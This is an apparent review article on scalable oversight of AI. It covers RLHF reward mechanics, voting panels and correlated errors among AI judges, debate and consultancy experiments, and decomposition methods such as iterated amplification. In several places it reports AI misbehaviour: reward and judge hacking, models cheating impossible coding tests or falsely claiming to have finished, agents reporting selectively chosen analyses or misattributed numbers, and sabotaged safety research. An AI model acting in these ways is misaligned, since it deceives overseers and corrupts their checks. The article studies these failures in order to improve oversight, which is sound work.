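# Collective intelligence and multi-agent systems as approaches to scalable AI oversight

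## The problem of checking AI work that is hard to judge

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work is too hard, or too plentiful, for the supervisor to check unaided. In most of this supervision, a person or another model reads an answer, a program or a report and decides whether to accept it. Some proposals give this job to a group instead of a single judge. The group can consist of people, AI systems or both, and its members may vote, divide a question into parts, argue before a judge, trade on predictions or work as an organised team.

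People already need help checking AI work in ordinary office tasks. Suppose a sales manager asks an AI system how far sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. The system writes and runs a program, then returns a few neat paragraphs on methods and results, but the program tried only one price, $1,000. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed this analysis and seven others to ten marketing and sales professionals with no work experience in programming or data science. On every task, participants were warned in a highlighted note that the AI often made mistakes, and they had to restate its method in their own words. The three who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of $8 in pay. Five of the ten noticed that the program had tried only one price. In another task, the AI looked for the best way to raise sales but considered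 only values within the ranges in the company's past data, and none of the ten noticed this limit.

In a follow-up survey, Virk and Liu laid out the method in separate steps, and eight of nine people caught the flaw of using a single price. When they added two alternative methods beside each step, only four of nine did. The samples are tiny, and the model behind the analyses, Llama 3.1 70B, is long out of date. But the experiment tested how well readers spot flaws, and many of the flaws they missed required no technical knowledge to see.

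Experts have a different difficulty, because some faults leave no trace in a finished report. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) studied AI agents, which are systems that take a series of actions towards a goal, often using software tools. They gave the agents the same data and the same question, such as whether immigration lowers support for the welfare state, but opposing prior beliefs. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and chose one to report, and agents with opposite beliefs often reported opposite conclusions. Reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field then read summaries of 40 of these analyses, about as detailed as those in a published paper. For 31 of the 40, at least two of the three reviewers found no major error. Each analysis was defensible on its own, and the reviewers could not see the 99 models that the agent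 had left out.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) found a related fault in research papers written by AI agents. They traced 256 numerical claims from 18 papers back to the agents' files. About four in five of the numbers without proper support did exist in the files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. Someone who has only the paper cannot detect this error. Searching the files for each number doesn't help much either, because 87 to 95 percent of the misattributed numbers passed that test.

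Reviewers can do better with AI help, though how much better is uncertain. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) planted 36 errors in an AI-written paper and gave eight machine-learning researchers an hour to find them. Four had the paper and the code but no AI tools, and together they found one planted error. The other four could also question audit agents, which are AI systems with access to the full record of the research. They found 3.5 planted errors each on average, fourteen times the average without AI tools, but still missed about nine-tenths of them. The study was very small and was run by the people who built the audit agents.

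### How a verdict becomes a reward

A missed error in a sales analysis may lead to one bad decision, but a missed error during training does more harm because developers use the verdict to change the model. The common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers show a person two answers from the model, and the person marks the better one. They use many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which scores new answers. Then they gradually adjust the original model to produce answers with higher scores. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another AI system does the comparing. One example is Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which the AI judge works from written principles. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes this method as a partial substitute for continuous human judgement.

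Training on judges' preferences can reward wrong answers that judges find convincing. In the usual formulation, answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), and the predicted chance that the judge prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). The formula has no term for correctness. Suppose A is polished but wrong, B is correct but awkward, and judges prefer A in 70 percent of comparisons. The best fit then puts r(A) above r(B) by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and training moves the model towards A. Random slips do less harm. If judges pick the wrong answer by accident one time in five, the correct answer still gets the higher score. Collecting more comparisons averages out these accidents, but it only gives a more precise measurement of a mistake that most judges share.

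Training on human approval also creates a selection effect, which is central to the argument of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Training removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the errors that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. A model can therefore seem to improve faster than it does. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One of their examples is deciding whether a set of safety experiments provides any evidence of how a model will behave once people rely on it.

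Reward hacking, the extreme form of the problem, means earning a high training reward by exploiting faults in the way developers award it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an imaginary cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess in an office. The robot can earn the reward by disabling its own vision or covering the mess with something it cannot see through. Exploiting a weakness in the judge is called judge hacking. Coding tasks with no honest solution are a convenient way to test for such behaviour. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures for two spring 2026 models on such tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29 percent of samples. Testers can easily recognise these cases because they know the task is impossible, but nobody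 has that knowledge in everyday use.

The phrase "scalable oversight" comes from the same 2016 paper. Amodei and colleagues supposed that developers want to judge the robot by how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so developers rely on a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. The difficulty at that point was the time needed for checking. By 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues were defining the problem in terms of ability, as "supervising systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task" (quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026). A few more hours would be enough to judge the robot's work, but might not help a supervisor who is less skilled than the system. Time also remains a problem. *Comprehension Audits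 to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports finding no literature on how human oversight could keep up with the volume of code and experiments that AI systems now produce.

### Why a group might judge better than its members

Four ideas, all much older than AI, give reasons to try using a group to check this work. If judges make mistakes independently, the mistakes tend to cancel out when their verdicts are combined, and panels that vote rely on this. A question too large for one judge may split into smaller ones that several people or models can each handle. Decomposition relies on this, as does amplification, in which a supervisor consults many copies of an AI assistant. An opponent who gains from exposing a fault has a reason to look for it, so in debate two AI systems argue against each other and a judge decides which wins. Finally, someone who knows what others do not may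 reveal it if rewarded for accuracy, as in prediction markets and a design called market making.

A particular group may not meet these conditions. Ten copies of one model are hardly independent judges, and Bowkis and colleagues expect shared weights, training and data to make AI-written research more correlated than human research. But division of labour may be less demanding than it looks, because a specialist who cannot name the right answer may still be able to say that a given answer is wrong. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) presents a method that uses many such partial labels to estimate a system's accuracy on tasks that no single expert can judge.

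Most of these designs appeared within a few years of each other. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues mainly considered how to make the most of a few expensive verdicts, for instance by showing a system its reward for only a tenth of its attempts during training. Three proposals in 2018 gave the judge help from AI. Paul Christiano and colleagues described iterated amplification, which trains a better AI assistant on the answers that a person reaches with the help of many assistants. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate. Jan Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which people evaluate each new model with help from models trained earlier, in the same way, on easier evaluations. In 2020 Evan Hubinger added market making, in which one model forecasts the verdict a person will reach and another tries to shift the forecast with arguments. These methods remain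 largely experimental. In October 2026 *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* could point to no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of ways to make agents reliable, calls it premature to rank debate and recursive reward modelling for agents in real use.

### How researchers test an oversight method

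Researchers test oversight methods by giving a judge questions that somebody else can answer but the judge cannot. Without a known answer, they would have no way to score the judge.

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed one way to test oversight methods, now known as sandwiching. It uses a model that is more able at a task than non-experts but less able than experts. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model using the oversight method being tested, and the experts take no part until they evaluate the result. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) explains that the measure of the method is the gap between what the model achieves under non-expert supervision and under expert supervision.

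Bowman and colleagues ran an early test in 2022, using fixed correct answers in place of the experts. People who could chat with a language model answered hard questions better than people alone or the model alone, and they reported cross-examining the model. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the data and found a simpler explanation. Participants may have answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise accepted the model's answer. On questions of factual knowledge, those who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This fits the simpler explanation but does not prove that the questioning did harm, because people may have talked longer when the question was harder. The strategy beats either the person or the model alone as long as the person can answer some questions that the model gets wrong, so its advantage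 fades as models improve.

Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 192 people, on questions that an older model, GPT-4, got right 75 percent of the time. Participants knew the model was usually but not always correct. Reading arguments for both answers before the conversation gave no overall advantage, although it raised accuracy when the model was wrong. In another study by the same group, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

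Human participants are slow and expensive, so much of the research uses models instead. In a weak-judge experiment, the judge is a model less able at the task than the model it judges, and the correct answer, known to the experimenters (the ground truth), takes the place of the expert. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used this method on nine sets of two-choice questions, with Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 arguing and several weaker models among the judges. In some sets, the stronger model could read an article that the judge could not see. In others, both had the same information but differed in skill. A skill gap is closer to the situation that worries people, but it is harder to arrange. Bowman's 2023 talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes one attempt, which uses science questions written by people with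 PhD-level training. Specialists in other fields do badly on these questions even after searching the web for half an hour or more.

Both kinds of experiment usually leave out training the models on the judge's verdicts, the stage where a weak judge would do the most damage. Kenton and colleagues, for example, point out that they prompted their models to argue rather than training them this way.

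A judge's score also needs a baseline. The obvious one is the weak judge answering alone, but for groups of AI systems, *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues for a stricter one. It defines the collaboration gain as Γ = Φ_M / Φ_S, where Φ_M is the group's performance and Φ_S is the best performance a single agent can achieve with the same total computing budget. Working together produces a gain only if Γ exceeds 1, so a panel of five judges has to beat a single judge given five times the computing budget of each panel member.

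The most common comparison in debate experiments is consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge may question it. In the standard form, the experimenters assign the side. The rules in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tell the consultant that it is equally likely to defend a correct or an incorrect position, so a judge who always believes the consultant will be right half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) attributes the poorer verdicts in consultancy to the judge not knowing whether the consultant is defending a correct answer. Kenton and colleagues intend consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, where feedback cannot separate right answers from wrong ones, and they concede that it is probably an easy baseline to beat.

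In open consultancy the consultant chooses which answer to argue for, which is closer to how people use AI systems in practice. When the consultant in Kenton and colleagues' experiments could choose, it picked the correct answer on 88 percent of the questions with an article, 84 percent of the text questions without one and 71 percent of those with images. A judge who always believed the consultant would match those figures without catching a single error. The real judges tended to do this, as the consultant convinced them about as easily when it was wrong as when it was right. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar pattern for two AI judges on claims about Covid and the climate. A single consultant produced larger gains than debate when it was right but sharp losses when it was wrong, while debate gave steadier results.

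When Fabien Roger introduced the term in 2024, he meant a tougher version in which the consultant's training reward is the judge's stated confidence in the consultant's side, so the consultant learns to convince. Recchia and colleagues agree that this would be the harder test, but note that even the version without this training has proved difficult to beat reliably.

Accuracy may be the wrong thing to compare. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that the usual debate experiments do not carry over to other designs, and propose measuring how much a method favours an AI system that tells the truth over one that deceives. On such a measure, a judge who believes every consultant scores zero, even if the consultants are right 84 percent of the time.

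## Pooling the verdicts of many judges

The simplest way to use a group as a checker is to ask several judges the same question and go with the majority. The mathematical case for this is the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem, which concerns a vote between two options, one of them correct. Condorcet assumed that every judge has the same probability p of voting correctly, that p is above one half, and that the votes are independent, so that learning whether one judge is right reveals nothing about the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that under these conditions, the majority of an odd-numbered panel becomes more reliable as the panel grows, and its chance of being right approaches 1. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) also lists the conditions that there are exactly two options and that nobody abstains.

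The chance of a correct majority is the sum of the chances of every outcome in which more than half the judges are right. If five judges are each right 70 percent of the time, exactly three are right with probability 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309, exactly four with probability 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360, and all five with probability 0.7⁵ = 0.168. The total is 83.7 percent, and with nine judges it rises to 90.1 percent. But pooling lowers accuracy when the judges are poor. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of five is right 31.7 percent of the time, and a majority of nine only 26.7 percent.

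### When judges make the same mistakes

Independence is the condition most likely to fail. A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but the judges may still have read the same misleading report or learned the same faulty method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such influences common causes and notes that they usually make errors coincide. AI judges share many common causes, since they learn from overlapping text and all read the same answer, so they can fail together without deliberately coordinating.

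Suppose each judge is right 80 percent of the time on four-fifths of cases, but only 30 percent of the time on the remaining fifth, where the evidence is misleading. Each judge is still right 70 percent of the time overall. Yet even if the judges vote independently within each type of case, a majority of five is now right only 78.6 percent of the time. Larger panels peak at just under 81 percent, then fall back towards 80, because adding judges makes the wrong verdict more likely on the misleading cases. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a jury theorem with the more modest conclusion that large crowds beat small groups but remain fallible.

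The error correlation r measures how far two judges' mistakes coincide. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the judges always err on the same cases. Let each of K judges be wrong with probability e, and score a verdict 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Each score has variance e(1−e). The sum of the scores has K of these variances, plus a covariance of r·e(1−e) for each of the K(K−1) ordered pairs of judges. Dividing by K² gives the variance of the panel's mean error:

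e(1−e)[1 + (K−1)r] / K

If r is 0, the variance shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. If r is positive, it levels off at r·e(1−e), a result that leads *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) to compare such a panel to an echo chamber. Independent judges would have a variance of e(1−e) divided by their number. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

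K / [1 + (K−1)r]

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.7), or about 1.4, independent judges. A thousand would also be equivalent to about 1.4, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation.

This number describes how much the panel's mean error fluctuates, which differs from how often the majority is right. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, model each verdict as the result of a hidden score, part of which all the judges share. If p is the probability that each judge is right, ρ is the correlation between hidden scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the majority error rate of an infinitely large panel is Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ). *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the same limit. For judges who are right 80 percent of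 the time, with ρ at 0.6, the limit is about 14 percent, compared with 20 percent for a single judge, so adding any number of judges removes less than a third of the error.

### What happens when AI models vote

Asking one model repeatedly is close to asking it once. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) built juries by sampling a single model several times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary. On a deliberately tricky test of choosing the better of two responses, the error correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for juries made from a single Qwen3 model and 0.66 to 0.71 for those made from a single MiniMax model. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3 percent of the time alone and 48.2 percent with five votes. Five independent votes from a judge this weak would have lowered accuracy to about 43 percent, so the correlation helped in this case. Yang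 and colleagues also tested juries of models from different families, which did worse than independent errors would predict. They conclude that mixing families under a shared prompt does not restore independence.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures how much mixing models can achieve. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similar judges could not raise that figure above 2.6. Some of the errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli included many items on which people disagree, but the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent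 ones on items where at least 80 percent of the annotators agreed.

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1 percent of those unanimous verdicts were wrong, whereas only about 0.02 percent would be expected if the judges were independent. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation between them. Pairs from the same family were only slightly more correlated than other pairs, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies.

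Two other studies compared a vote among models with the best single model. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, tested how well 16 small models could judge whether another model's solution was correct, then tried every three-judge jury drawn from the best five. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) pooled 15 models' answers to multiple-choice legal questions.

| Study and task | Models voting | Majority right | Best single model right |
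|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, another set of sentence pairs | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, the more plausible of two hypotheses | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Kohli, the better of two responses | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Laddha and colleagues, best jury | 3 | 89.61% | 89.55% |

The jury's lead of 0.06 points in the last row is smaller than the sampling error, and the jury used three times as many verdicts. These judges were also given a reference answer, which nobody has when overseeing work beyond their ability.

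Comparing a panel with the best single judge is a little unfair to the panel, because identifying that judge requires the correct answers, and oversight is for cases where nobody has them. On the first set of sentence pairs, Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5 percent individually, so the vote gained 4.5 points over a judge picked at random. Voting seems to protect reasonably well against choosing a bad judge, but it has not outperformed a good one.

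Pooling can do better when the judges work from different information. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used a single model with three different forms of input to classify speakers in city council meetings. Between 24 and 30 percent of each version's errors were unique to that version, and the majority vote scored 87.7 percent, higher than any of the three alone. This is only one classification task, but it suggests that giving judges different information may help more than using models from different companies.

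It makes sense for a panel to require more than a simple majority if accepting a bad program does more harm than rejecting a good one. Suppose each of five judges would approve a bad program 25 percent of the time. All five would approve it about once in a thousand times if their verdicts were independent, but one time in four if they were perfectly correlated. Li and Hai tested rules for choosing the number of approvals on 174,384 votes by 28 models, which checked facts, mathematical solutions, code and the truth of answers. Most of the gain came from choosing the threshold according to how harmful each mistake was, which cut the average loss from 60.25 to 52.50 on their scale while assuming independence. Taking the measured correlations into account cut it further, to 50.77.

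### Measuring how alike two models are

How often two models agree is a poor measure of their similarity, because accurate models agree mostly by both being right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, where each question has three wrong options, models choosing randomly among them would match 33 percent of the time, but pairs of models matched 60 percent of the time on average. On a larger leaderboard with 349 models, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent expected by chance.

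Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, instead use all the questions and correct for accuracy. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), is (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp). They calculate the observed agreement, c_obs, by multiplying the probabilities that the two models give to each option, adding up these products for each question and averaging over questions. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than that. If two models on average give the right answer a probability of 0.9 on four-option questions, their expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1/3, or 0.813. If their observed agreement is 0.90, CAPA is 0.087/0.187, or about 0.46.

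Both groups found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' data, this held even after they accounted for shared developers and similar size. This is a problem for oversight because people will want to use the most capable judges, and will rely on them most where they cannot spot the errors themselves. The models in both studies are old by now, but newer models also share errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared recent language-model judges with Jev, a classifier with a very different design that returns only probabilities for the permitted verdicts and writes no reasoning. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0 percent of the time, compared with the 50.3 percent expected if their errors were independent. Some of this agreement may reflect a difference in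 rating habits between the judges and the people who supplied the labels.

Judges also overrate models that are similar to them. A judge that shares a model's mistake will mark the mistake correct. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, a large Qwen model judged 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the same questions in multiple-choice form. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher scores even after controlling for accuracy.

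Favouritism towards a model family is hard to measure because that family's answers may simply be better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four families compare answers from all four, but no judge saw its own output. Measuring how often each judge favoured its own family over the others was misleading. Qwen looked heavily biased and Yi almost fair, mainly because Qwen's answers were strong and Yi's weak. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared how much support each family's answers got from that family's judge and from the other judges. By this measure, all four families showed favouritism, of 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. This may be partly because judges could predict text from their own family more easily. Changing the make-up of the panel changed 18.5 percent of outcomes relative to a balanced panel. A panel of a company's older models would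 probably be lenient when judging its newest one.

### Does diversity beat ability?

One possible response to shared mistakes is to choose judges for their differences rather than their skill. The best-known argument for this is Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In their simulation, 2,000 points lie on a circle, each with a random value, and simple programs called agents look for the highest. Each agent has three step lengths between 1 and 20. For each length, it checks the point that many places ahead and moves there if the value is higher. It stops when none of its steps brings an improvement. In a group, each agent continues from where another stopped. Ten agents picked at random did better together than the ten best individual agents. Hong and Page argue that the best agents tend to be similar, so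 they get stuck at the same points.

They also proved that, if four assumptions hold and the group and pool sizes are suitable, a randomly drawn group outperforms an equally large group of the best individuals from the pool. The assumptions are that no agent always finds the highest point alone, that whenever one agent is stuck below that point another can improve on its result, that there is a single best agent, and that extra copies of an agent add nothing.

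Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, argues that this theorem is little more than a restatement of its assumptions. Suppose there are six agents, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws almost certainly select all six, who together always find the highest point. Keeping the fifty best results from 10,000 throws selects fifty copies of the best agent, which by assumption do no better than one. The theorem therefore compares a group containing every agent with a single agent, and gives an employer no guidance on choosing fifty different people. Thompson also reran the simulation. Random groups did beat the best agents, but groups chosen to be as different as possible did worse than the typical random group, so she credits randomness rather than diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a later replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat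 ability but that these models give no reliable evidence of when.

Thompson's objection has less force for AI than for employees, because developers can make fifty copies of their best model, and the jury measurements confirm that the copies add almost nothing. Hong and Page's agents can see the value of every point they visit, so the group always recognises an improvement when a member finds one. A panel of judges can't do this, which is a more serious difficulty for oversight. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, for 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but when models were wrong they usually chose the same wrong option, and that option won the vote. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier research in which diversity counted for more when groups estimated a quantity, while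 ability tended to count for more on hard technical problems, which make up much of the AI work that people struggle to check.

### Talking before the vote

Judges can also discuss a case before they vote. This helps most when one of them has noticed something that the others can confirm once they hear it. In the sales analysis described earlier, half the readers missed that the program had tried only one price, but any of them could have seen it if someone had pointed it out. In the example with misleading evidence, discussion that cleared up half of the misleading cases would raise a five-judge majority from 78.6 to 86.4 percent, which adding more judges could never achieve. This is why Dietrich and Spiekermann hold that their theorem restores the importance of deliberation, which seems unnecessary if large crowds are infallible.

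Pooling verdicts helps less when judges defer to one another. If four of five judges adopt the view of the first to speak, the panel is no better than that speaker. *The more the merrier?* reviews evidence that members of human groups sometimes learn from discussion, but that polarisation, free-riding and groupthink can seriously harm the result. According to its own study, large groups may be a poor choice for complex problems whose right answer is hard to demonstrate, even without these social effects. Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020), in *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, compared two arrangements. In one, people worked alone and the best solution was selected afterwards. In the other, each person built on the previous person's solution. Which arrangement did better depended on the solvers' skill and the complexity of the problem.

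Results from pooling the verdicts of AI judges have so far been discouraging. Laddha and colleagues had three models give separate verdicts, then criticise and revise them for up to five rounds, with a majority vote if they still disagreed. Every version did worse than its strongest member alone. The best version, which used three copies of one model, scored 0.77 points lower, and the best mixed group scored 3.29 points lower. Laddha and colleagues suspect that a bare verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives the models little to discuss, so a model that had been right can adopt another's confident error.

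Yang and colleagues saw large gains when a weak judge exchanged rebuttals with a strong one. Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1, for instance, rose 24 points from their first-round result to 89.7 percent. But GLM-5.1 scored 90.0 percent on the same test by itself, so the weak judge may have just deferred to the strong one. The software also substituted a default verdict whenever it could not read a reply, and did not record how often this happened.

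Researchers often call this kind of exchange between judges "multi-agent debate", but it differs from debate as a method of scalable oversight. Judges in a discussion are all supposed to look for the right answer, and they may change their minds before they vote. In a debate before a judge, the debaters try to win and have no vote, and they don't need to be independent of each other or reach agreement. The outcome depends on whether the judge, who may be one person or a panel, can recognise a sound objection after an opponent has pointed it out.

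## Splitting a hard question into easier ones

Every judge on a panel reads the whole answer, so voting helps little when the answer is too long or difficult for any of them to judge. Decomposition gives each judge a smaller job. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, use the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A person who cannot say which is better may be able to decide after learning what each would cost, whom each would serve badly and how often each would break down. These questions can be split again, for instance by dividing cost into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city.

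### Iterated amplification and its relatives

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei turned this idea into a training method. It starts with a person, H, and an untrained model, X. H receives a question, writes a sub-question that would help, and gets an answer from a copy of X. After a fixed number of sub-questions, H answers the original question. This step is called amplification because H can do more with the copies than without them. In the next step, distillation, X trains on many pairs of questions and final answers until it can directly give the kind of answer H reached with help. The improved X then becomes H's assistant, and the loop repeats.

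At first X answers at random, so H gets useful results only on questions that need no help. X learns to answer those. H can then rely on X for simple sub-questions and answer slightly harder questions, which X learns next. To save H's time, a second model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, and it produces most of the training data. H has to keep supplying new examples because X's answers change as X improves. What counts as a good answer depends on what H chooses to ask and how H weighs the replies, not on an outside score. In the transit example, this includes deciding how much disruption a cheaper system is worth.

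If all went well, X would eventually approximate an enormous team of copies of H. Paul Christiano calls the idealised team HCH, a recursive abbreviation of "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person can send questions to copies of herself, each of whom can send questions to further copies, and so on without limit. If everyone asked five questions, the tenth level down would hold almost 10 million people. Nobody could assemble such a team, but the idea separates the question of whether HCH would give good answers from the question of whether a trained model would behave like HCH.

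Recursive reward modelling uses a similar loop to judge work. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) start with a model trained on a person's unaided judgements. Each model then helps the person evaluate a more capable one. To judge an AI-written fantasy novel, for example, the person might use assistants that summarise the plot, track the characters' development and check the grammar. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, so the person can train the assistants first.

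The method works only if evaluating something is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues concede that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, but expect it to hold if the system must also explain its answer. The list of things to evaluate also has to be complete. If no assistant checks whether the novel copies another book, nothing in the reward discourages the new model from copying. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose the list and another look for omissions.

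### How mistakes add up

Leike and colleagues left open whether mistakes accumulate from one level to the next. Suppose a question splits into five, and each of those splits into five, down to a third level of 125 questions. Suppose also that each of the 125 answers is right 99 percent of the time, the errors are independent, and the final answer depends on every one of them. Then the final answer is right with probability 0.99¹²⁵, or about 28 percent, even if nobody makes a mistake when combining the answers. If each of the 31 combining steps is also 99 percent reliable, the probability falls to about 21 percent.

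Redundancy can correct many of the errors in the lowest-level answers. If three independent copies answer each question and the majority wins, the majority is wrong only about three times in 10,000, and all 125 answers are right 96 percent of the time. But copies of one model share many of their mistakes. If half of each copy's errors fall on questions that mislead every copy, all 125 answers are right only about 53 percent of the time, and adding more copies barely helps. A separate check may help more. A checker that catches nine in ten wrong answers and sends them back for another attempt would raise the original 28 percent to 87 percent, provided that second attempts are as reliable as first ones and the checker never rejects a correct answer.

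The result also depends on whether the question can tolerate a wrong part. A cost estimate may still be useful with one bad figure, but one bad step can invalidate a proof. Suppose each combining step succeeds as long as four of its five inputs are right. If the inputs are 99 percent reliable, a step fails because of bad inputs about once in a thousand times, and errors become rarer at each level. If the combining goes wrong 1 percent of the time, the final answer is still right about 99 percent of the time. But even with perfect combining, errors become more common at each level if more than about 13 percent of the answers at the bottom are wrong.

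### Early experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested their training loop on five kinds of puzzle with known answers. In one, a rule sent each of 64 items to another item, and the model had to find where an item ended up after as many as 63 applications. To find the result of 32 applications, one can find the result of 16 and then apply the rule 16 more times. In another puzzle, the model had to find the shortest distance between two points in a network. A hand-written program split the questions in place of a person.

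The models learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers, although each question took about twice as much computation. This training used the program between 6,000 and 24,000 times per puzzle, whereas ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers. Accuracy fell slightly with each extra level of splitting, because answering a harder question correctly requires correct answers to several easier ones. So the loop can work without correct answers from outside, at least when a good way to split the question is known. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments do not show whether people can split interesting real-world questions.

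Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied this with human participants. Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) describes a test that used short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant judged a single step of an argument, without seeing the review or the other steps. Participants spotted implausible steps in some of the arguments for false claims, but they disagreed so much about individual steps that Ought considered the method brittle, even for arguments only a few steps long.

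OpenAI tried the approach on entire novels. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, used a fixed program to cut each book into passages. A version of GPT-3 summarised each passage, then summarised groups of summaries until one summary covered the book. Human raters compared pairs of summaries, and the model trained on their choices. The raters saw only the text the model had been given for those summaries. Having them read the whole book would have made each judgement more than fifty times as expensive.

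For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, none of which the model had seen in training, and rated summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored a 6, as did some human-written ones, but on average the model's summaries scored well below those written by humans. Summaries of whole books scored lower than the individual steps because errors from every level carried into the final summary. Training on the full tree of summaries produced no better results than training on the first group of passages and their combined summary.

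Splitting the text caused some of the mistakes. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand, and the model, which was given only that passage, described a marriage proposal. The rest of the chapter shows that the request was for a dance. Wu and colleagues expected similar trouble with mystery novels, where a detail's importance may become clear only hundreds of pages later.

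### Dividing up the search for faults

Decomposition can help oversight more directly by splitting up the checking. Virk and Liu did this on a small scale when they laid out the sales analysis in separate steps, which helped readers find its flaw. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, November 2026) applied the idea to the code behind AI safety research, some of which had been subtly sabotaged. Many AI agents worked in parallel, each investigating one narrowly defined way the research might have been sabotaged. This design drew loosely on an earlier method called Extract-and-Evaluate.

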